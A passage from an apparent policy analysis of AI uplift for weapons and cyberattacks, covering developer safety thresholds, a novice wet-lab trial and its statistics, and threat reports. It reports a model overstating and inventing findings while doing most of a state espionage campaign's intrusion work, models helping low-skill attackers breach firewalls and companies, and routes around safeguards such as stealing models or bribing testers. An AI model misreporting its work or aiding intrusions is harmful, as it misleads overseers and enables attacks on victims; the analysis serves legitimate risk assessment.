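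Anthropic replies that AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, so it gives less weight to short exercises. Planning is also only part of an operation. If planning takes 70 of a project's 600 working days, a model that cuts it to 2 days shortens the project by about 11 percent. But a team that has to make a new plan after every failure gains much more. If the 600 days include five 70-day rounds of planning, cutting each round to 2 days would shorten the project to 260 days.

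The model may be less useful in the later rounds, when a team has to revise a failed plan. Anthropic's testers found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. But even a modest time saving can matter to a group that expects the police to find it within a year.

### A team that lacks one skill

A group can have excellent chemists and nobody who understands logistics, which the first premise overlooks by treating expertise as a single quality. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic reported that its operational planning covered things a scientist would miss. Several other experts said the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

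A developer can reply that a government would hire the consultant anyway, so the model saves it only a fee and some time. That is a good reply when the skill is common. But if only a few hundred people in the world have the skill and none of them will help, the government can't buy a substitute, and a model that supplied the skill could make the project possible.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 reliably combines and extends published knowledge but rarely produces anything its reviewers considered new. The model therefore can't replace most world-class experts, although Anthropic thinks it may already be able to in a few areas.

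### More attacks by the same people

A model can also let skilled attackers do more of what they already do. The cyberattack template's definition of uplift leaves this out, as Goemans and colleagues concede. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers it for cyberattacks. Its High level, the lower of its two levels, includes models that remove the obstacles to running cyber operations at scale, even if they don't make any individual attacker more skilled.

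For biological and chemical weapons, a developer can reply that laboratory work limits the number of attempts and that a chatbot can't do that work. This reply depends on what equipment the model can control. OpenAI's upper level, Critical, covers a model that could do all the work of producing a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. With such a model, the number of skilled people would no longer limit the number of attempts.

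### Money without expertise

The fifth premise fails for a group with $5 million and no scientists. Such a group normally has to hire experts, and anyone it approaches may refuse, cheat it or go to the police. An unguarded model removes that risk. Clymer and colleagues' red-team results wouldn't cover this group.

The best available reply is that money can't replace the expertise needed to use the model. Anthropic reports that in the chemical tests, the model gave more help to users with more scientific expertise. It adds that getting a model's best scientific work still takes scientific knowledge, skill with language models and often repeated attempts. A group without these would get much less help for the same money.

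This reply makes the second premise harder to defend. If the model gives its best help to experts, a developer can't assume that they gain little from it. Both claims can be true only if the experts could have done almost as well alone. The developer has to test this by comparing experts with and without the model, because the quality of the model's answers doesn't show how much experts gain from them.

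The group could also hire a recent graduate and someone skilled with AI models, both far easier to find than a world-leading specialist. The question is then how much expertise a user needs before the model can supply the rest.

Anthropic's assessment of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, runs against the usual argument that unskilled attackers are the main danger. Anthropic considers the model's uplift limited for attackers who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up those who already have expertise.

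### How the frameworks describe the attacker

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. The table gives Anthropic's wording from July 2026 and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording current in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

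| Framework | Threshold | Attacker | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical or biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | None | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "a well-resourced team" | For example, "millions of dollars" | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical, High | "novice" actors | None | None |
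| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical, Critical | "an expert", or nobody if the model works alone | None | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Cybersecurity, Critical | None named | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None | None |

Only Anthropic mentions a sum of money, in a footnote that gives an example of a well-resourced team. None of these thresholds includes how long an operation lasts, so a red team can't use them to work out how much delay a safeguard has to cause.

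The word "novice" also changes meaning between documents. OpenAI applies it to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is close to Anthropic's example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Clymer and colleagues use it for someone with little or no relevant experience. A history graduate is therefore a novice in their safety case but probably not in OpenAI's framework. A study that recruited history graduates could find no uplift even if people with biology degrees would gain a lot.

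Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources and doesn't mention skill. A doctoral student with $2,000 fits that description, but is probably too skilled to count as a novice under OpenAI's. A group with $5 million and no scientists is probably too rich for Google DeepMind's description, but would fit OpenAI's if one member had a basic technical background.

Some frameworks count help for experts as a risk even at their lower levels. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, rates the risk as medium if a model gives some assistance to an expert with doctoral-level education who is developing a known threat. The rating rises to high if the model gives meaningful help to such an expert developing a novel threat, or to someone with a general scientific education developing a known one.

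The frameworks also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for its High level is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed date keeps developers from using a competitor's recent model as the baseline. But an attacker who gained something important from a 2023 model would count as uplifted under OpenAI's baseline and not under Anthropic's.

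The thresholds are also vague about the amount of harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent. It has since rewritten its policy, but the new thresholds still use words such as "significantly" and "catastrophic" without figures.

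### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic had to apply its two chemical and biological thresholds to a model that helped experts. The model came in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, and let only a few vetted partners use Mythos 5.

The first threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, so it treated the threshold as reached and applied the corresponding safeguards.

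CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it would enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy such a weapon, which would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

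An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a team has a 20 percent chance of success with a world-leading specialist and 4 percent without one. A model raises the chance without the specialist to 10 percent. The team is now two and a half times as likely to succeed, which is significant uplift, but the model has closed only 6 points of a 16-point gap and hasn't replaced the specialist. If 20 such teams tried, the model would add about one success and still not cross the threshold.

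Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model might have reached CB-2 came from the planning exercise. Two of three teams led by general biologists did better than all three teams led by subject specialists. The model also did well at predicting the properties of unpublished protein sequences, even when Anthropic gave it misleading data. Experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated.

However, Anthropic put most weight on two weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas and tended to produce overcomplicated designs. It also showed poor strategic judgement by going along with plans it had found flaws in, giving optimistic timelines, and missing how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic added that it couldn't test the model's biological designs in the real world.

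These weaknesses matter less if the team can compensate for them. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team includes support from recent PhDs from leading universities, who could reject some of the bad plans. But Anthropic reports that participants needed expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from speculation, and a team without the relevant specialist may be unable to do this. The designs have not been tested in the real world, so they could either work or fail.

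The wording of the threshold matters at least as much as this evidence. METR quotes the May 2025 version of the policy, in which the upper threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, for example by accelerating existing work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, which comes close to that description.

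Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the system card. In its changelog, Anthropic says it did this "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' documents, says in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the previous version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

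A good argument for the new wording is that a threshold based on acceleration needs a number to be workable, and the old one had none. But the new wording doesn't cover every kind of help that worries Anthropic. A reader who knows only that the model hasn't reached CB-2 wouldn't know that Anthropic thinks the model makes strong attackers more dangerous.

Anthropic acted on that view. It gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biological research and pass the affected requests to a weaker model, and it started a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. These measures are much of what its policy requires once a model reaches CB-2.

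The decision matters more for protection against theft. For models that reach the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, which matches OC4 attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet this recommendation alone. In the June card, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model. If Anthropic had found that the model had reached CB-2, the company would have fallen short of its own recommendation.

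Anthropic replies that it doesn't believe such attackers are making this a priority, or that they could get access to Mythos 5 more easily than to other models on the market. But attackers' intentions can change without warning, and the comparison with other models doesn't show that the risk is small. Overall, Anthropic estimates that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons is low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty.

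### The September decision and an outside review

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 comes to the same conclusions for a stronger model. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 and gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1.

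*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The decision relied mostly on experts' judgements of the model, and fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers also found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic hadn't asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had done so for other risks.

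A small panel of experts can easily miss how much a model helps some users. Suppose one expert in five has the knowledge and patience to get far more out of a model than the rest. A panel of three has a 51 percent chance of including no such person, and a panel of ten still has an 11 percent chance. A real team of attackers has months to find someone who works well with the model.

The reviewers suspect a similar problem in one automated test. They estimate that human participants in a sequence-design task had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. A developer who defines the attacker as a team with millions of dollars should budget far more for the model than the roughly $50 the reviewers calculate for this test, or explain why extra spending wouldn't help.

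### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's upper threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, doesn't name an attacker. As METR quotes it, OpenAI generally defines Critical as a capability that creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent". The cyber version in the 2025 framework concerns what a model can do against well-defended systems with little or no human direction. Because the model supplies the skill, OpenAI doesn't need to specify whose skill it adds to.

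This makes sense for deciding how capable the model is. It doesn't establish how strong OpenAI's safeguards should be, because the framework requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently without specifying which attackers they should protect against.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced cyber requests.

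Restricting access seems to let a company avoid defining an attacker, since a company that chooses its users doesn't have to guess how much money or skill a stranger has. It also answers some objections about experts, who can't use the full model to save time or fill a gap if the company turns them away. It reduces the number of possible attackers too. If one in 100,000 ordinary users wants to cause serious harm, a million users would include ten such people. Among 500 vetted users, the expected number is 0.05, even if the rate is one in 10,000.

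But the ten ordinary users still have a version of the same model, and they can try to get past its safeguards. OpenAI therefore still needs to define how much skill, money and time those safeguards must withstand. These limits become more important as the model improves, because a successful bypass gives the attacker a more capable model.

Developers also need to define the attacker for the restricted version, which faces different kinds of attack. Someone may lie to pass the vetting, take over a tester's account or steal the model. A lone novice is unlikely to manage any of these, while a criminal group might bribe a tester and an intelligence service might do all three. RAND's scale is about theft, so it suits these attacks better than it suits misuse.

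Restricted access therefore adds to the attacker limit and doesn't replace it. A company that offers both versions needs to define both the attacker who tries to get past the public safeguards and the usually much stronger attacker who tries to reach the full model. Anthropic's admission about state attackers and Mythos 5 concerns the second group. A safety case that defined only a novice with $30,000 would leave that group out.

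## Laboratory trials of whether novices gain from AI

Developers who worry most about novices assume that unskilled people fail mainly because they lack knowledge, and that a model can supply it. Researchers can test this with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how many in each group succeed at the same tasks. Aguirre and colleagues did this for cyberattacks. In biology, most trials have asked participants to write plans or answer questions, and the few laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial, with 153 participants.

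### Eight weeks in a laboratory with no teacher

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It advertised around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Eighty-one percent were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

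Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. Participants were then randomly assigned, 77 to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, but firewalls blocked every known AI tool. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added on day 28. The models ran without their safety filters.

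Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total. They worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, which was how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks.

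| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Later estimate for the three core tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
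| Later estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with language models did slightly worse on the main measure. The difference is far too small to mean anything, because two more successes would have put that group ahead.

### Nine successes are too few

The interval in the first row runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so it doesn't prove either that they gave uplift or that they didn't.

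A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group to complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90 percent power. The tasks were much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

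A standard formula gives the number of people each group would need:

> n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ depends on the power. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, and the researchers want 80 percent power.

1. For the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85.
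2. The square bracket is 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868, or about 0.176.
3. The squared difference is 0.066 × 0.066, or about 0.00436.
4. The result is 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people a group.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. That lowers z₁ to 1.645 and the required sample to about 250 people per group, still more than three times as many as they had. The formula slightly underestimates the required sample when outcomes are rare.

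Safety cases may depend on much smaller effects. In the invented example for the novice with $30,000, an unguarded model raised the average chance of success from 0.41 to 1.5 percent. Detecting such a change would take about 1,250 people in each group. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 2,500 people would cost $31 million, although some costs are fixed.

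The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval for the observed difference runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, so a gain that large doesn't fit the data. The forecasters also expected almost twice as many successes in the internet group as there were. Clymer and colleagues' uplift equations use experts' estimates of the chances of success, and in this case experts overestimated both the success rate without models and the gain from using them.

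### Signs of a modest gain

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later analyzed all five tasks together. Their analysis treats the effects on different tasks as related, so data from tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimate that language models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent.

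This estimate is more precise than the main result but rests on more assumptions. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. The estimate also assumes that the five tasks are a fair sample of the work, although they differ greatly in difficulty. Several versions of the analysis gave similar combined estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

The same analysis found that a model makes success in the whole core sequence an estimated 1.32 times as likely. Cubing the figure for one task would wrongly suggest that success in all three core tasks becomes almost three times as likely. This overstates the effect because the same able people tend to succeed at several tasks, and because a task that most people already manage leaves little room for improvement.

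Cell culture showed the clearest gain. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI models completed the task, compared with 63 percent of those without, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues included all participants, the difference narrowly missed significance. They also tested four tasks without using a stricter significance threshold to compensate. Four independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result needs confirmation in a second trial.

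Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people appear at every step, and someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A group that is only better at getting started will therefore be ahead at almost every step.

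Starting sooner could still help an attacker who has enough time to continue. A developer will miss this help by counting only finished work, and may overstate its danger by counting only early steps. One trial gave a ratio of 0.79 by one measure and 1.42 by another, so a developer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

### Participants compared with the attacker

Of the attackers defined in safety cases, Clymer and colleagues' novice most closely matches the novices in these trials, because the attacker in the other safety case, who has a $1,000 budget, attacks computers.

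| | Participants in the trial | Novice in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | At most two weeks in the relevant techniques, but half came from biological fields | Little or none |
| Time | 156 hours in eight weeks, with no study at home | More than two weeks, possibly years |
| Money | Laboratory and materials supplied | Less than $30,000 for everything |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Wants to cause large-scale harm |
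| Other people | No technical help, and staff enforced safety rules | No supervision, and may ask or pay others |

An attacker working 40 hours a week would work 156 hours in less than four weeks, so the trial represents one of the shorter attempts in the safety case. Long attempts may account for much of the risk, and a 40-week attempt at the same pace would give the attacker about ten times as many hours.

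Several of these differences could make the trial understate uplift. Participants weren't allowed to study at home, and their four hours of training may not have taught them to get the best from a model. Four in ten people in the group with models never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help a model identify what went wrong. A determined attacker might spend weeks learning to use the model well. METR adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it couldn't measure whether models help with those tasks.

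However, participants who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the cell culture task. Better training might have changed that, but the trial gives no direct evidence that it would.

Other differences could make the trial overstate uplift. The internet group couldn't post questions, send emails or use chat programs, all of which a real novice without a model could do, so the baseline was lower than it would be in reality. The participants also had a working laboratory, so knowledge was a larger part of what they lacked than it would be for an attacker without one. Suppose a model raises success from 6 to 12 percent among people who have everything they need, but only one would-be attacker in ten gets that far. The rates among all would-be attackers are then 0.6 and 1.2 percent. The model still doubles the chance of success, but the gain is 0.6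 percentage points instead of 6.

The tasks were also simpler than a real project. Hong and colleagues kept them separate, so participants never had to combine them from beginning to end, and they didn't have to hide what they were doing. If a real project usually fails at a stage where the model doesn't help, success in separate tasks exaggerates what the model adds.

It is harder to say whether differences in education and motivation raise or lower the measured effect. Biology students may understand a model's answer better than the safety case's novice would, or they may need it less. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the effect in cell culture, but a trial of this size would detect only a large difference. Stronger motivation would probably help attackers both with and without a model. Participants knew which group they were in, which might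 have discouraged those without models, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

Nobody can add these differences together to get a corrected figure. A developer can say which ones matter for the attacker it has defined and test them. For instance, it could give some participants a week of training with the model and others four hours, and see whether the gap between the groups widens.

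### Larger gains on paper

Novices gain more when they do the work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17 is about 3.4 times 5. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the interval printed with it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio.

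The gain depended heavily on the kind of task. In one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. In a long written exercise on virology, the group without models scored about the same as the group with them (0.58 against 0.53).

Anthropic's trials also test written work. The Claude Mythos Preview system card reports a trial of 33 biologists with doctorate-level training, in which those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Graders didn't consider even the best plans fully workable. The later planning exercise for Mythos 5 is weaker evidence about uplift, because graders estimated the time saved instead of measuring it against a comparison group. RAND's 2024 planning exercise, now mainly of historical interest, found no significant difference between plans written with and without the models of the time.

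*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two novice trials that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trials used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

A written test usually presents the problem in clear technical language, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many of the questions in biology tests, and that a novice may not know what to ask next or may not recognise a wrong answer. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent.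 Some of the difference may come from newer models, but some probably comes from the person asking the questions.

Written tests are also tidier than daily lab work, which OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes as full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI warns that tests built from pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss this. Trained scientists seem to face the same limit. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

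Even perfect advice helps novices less in the laboratory than in planning, because some lack the manual skill to carry it out. Suppose 50 percent of novices with the internet choose the right approach, compared with 90 percent of those with a model, and 30 percent of either group have the skill to finish. The model then adds 40 percentage points to the share who choose correctly, but only 12 to the share who finish, which rises from 15 to 27 percent. A trial with about 76 people per group would detect that 12-point difference only 58 percent of the time.

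This doesn't apply in the same way to cyberattacks, where the computer task can be the attack itself and an AI agent can carry it out, as in Sperisen and colleagues' tests.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Novices may fail in the laboratory because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing the work. If so, better models may help them only a little. But if they fail because the models give bad advice, the next generation of models could help them a lot.

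Hong and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and watching someone may teach manual skills better than text does. Models also often gave wrong answers on a core task that required analysing genetic sequences. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

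In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published a closer look at the records, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The paper examined whether participants chose the right materials and method, a part of that task they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, which made poor manual skills look like the main obstacle.

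But many of those 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the manual stage was as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count.

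If perfect advice had led all 60 to choose correctly and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or able than the rest, and so better at the manual work too.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect greater uplift in trials with newer models. This is reasonable, but better answers to old questions don't show what novices would have done with those answers.

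Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They warn biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group completed the cell culture task in eight weeks without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected the lack of a teacher to make that task difficult. But only 5 of the 76 completed all three core tasks, so inexperience still kept most people from finishing within eight weeks.

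### Results that arrive after the next model

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended in August 2025. Setting up the trial had taken four people more than a year. METR notes that companies launched four new leading models during the sessions, and that a developer typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

By October 2026, GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model in the trial, was 14 months old, and participants had been able to use it only in the last third of the sessions. No known laboratory trial had tested 2026 models by then, and Rodriguez and colleagues still treat such trials as future work in their November article. A developer making an inability argument for a 2026 model therefore has no direct laboratory evidence for it. The developer can use the 2025 trial as a baseline for how novices do with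 only the internet, but the trial doesn't measure their success rate with the new model.

METR proposes running a laboratory trial about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests predict real performance. If a trial found dangerous uplift, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. If a new trial started every six months and took eight months from the first session to publication, about as long as this one did, the result for a model released just after a trial began could take 14 months.

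That delay is tolerable only if the developer can still act on the result. METR says the plan assumes that the developer can at least partly reverse the release, and that it fails if the stakes between trials are too high. The developer of an open-weight model can't reverse its release, so it would need the evidence before releasing the model.

Companies can shorten the wait by recruiting participants before a model is finished or by adding new models to a trial already in progress. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 during their trial, but this makes the result harder to interpret because someone who succeeds in the seventh week may have learned most of what they needed from an older model.

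### What researchers cannot ethically test

Researchers cannot ask novices to produce a dangerous pathogen and count how many succeed. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that no participant came close to making a weapon. An outside ethics board approved the trial, and a panel of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results. Because the tasks were harmless and separate, someone has to judge how well they represent the work of making a dangerous pathogen.

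The most realistic trial would also be the most dangerous to run, because it would cover obtaining materials, avoiding detection and combining the stages, and some participants would leave knowing more about each. Researchers can test some of these stages separately or with people who already have the skills. But METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder, partly because success at something new is harder to define than success at an established task. It wants researchers to start testing designs for such trials now.

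Researchers also cannot recruit people who intend mass harm, and nobody knows how paid volunteers differ from them in persistence, caution or the ability to work alone.

Concern about misuse can also affect what gets published. A panel reviewing publication risks might clear a trial that finds little uplift but withhold details of one that finds a lot. The published trials could then look more reassuring than the complete evidence. A developer with access to unpublished results should disclose in its safety case that they exist and let an outside reviewer read them, even if it can't publish them.

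## Recorded cyberattacks by weak and strong groups

AI developers, cloud companies and security firms publish threat reports after they catch an attacker. These reports describe real attacks rather than tests with paid volunteers. The cases help test the claim that people with little skill gain from a model while experts and governments gain almost nothing.

### Two espionage groups

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known strong group. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 and called well resourced and professionally coordinated. The company confirmed a handful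 of successful intrusions and spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the total working time was at most about 14 percent in either example.

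These figures leave out skills the group needed before and during the attack. It built its own software to coordinate many copies of the model, which a novice might not be able to do. It also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Experienced operators can probably spot a false claim of success faster than a beginner.

Outsiders can verify very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records. Some security researchers complained about this when the report came out, and some doubted that the model had done so much of the work independently. Anthropic inferred the model's share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. If Anthropic recorded 100 hours of work, 85 of them by the model,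 and the group did another 50 hours by hand or with other software, the model's true share would be 57 percent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a newer case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic says the group used AI throughout its operations, but doesn't estimate how much of the work the model did.

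### Break-ins by people with little skill

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. They also used stolen records to build a website where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

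Anthropic offers the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't say what this activist could do before using AI. The campaign used a previously undocumented software flaw. Anthropic reports that Claude helped develop the exploit, which could therefore be evidence of a capable model, a capable person or both.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services and broke into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, according to Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns*. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that the attacker was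 one person or a small group without state resources.

The attacker then stole password databases from several victims and tried to reach their backups, which Amazon thinks may have been preparation for ransomware. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker moved on whenever a target had good defences. Amazon concludes that the advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". The cyberattack template wouldn't count most of that advantage as uplift.

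The clearest evidence of a model supplying missing skill comes from an attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* cites researchers who recovered the agents' full session logs and concluded that the agent provided much of the structure and technical execution the attacker seemed to lack. The model made him better at breaking in but not good enough at hiding, and Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that he left serious gaps in his own work.

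Investigators could judge this person's skill because they could read his requests. More often they have to infer skill from the attack itself, and Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. An analyst who sees only the victim's network may mistake a novice using a good model for an expert.

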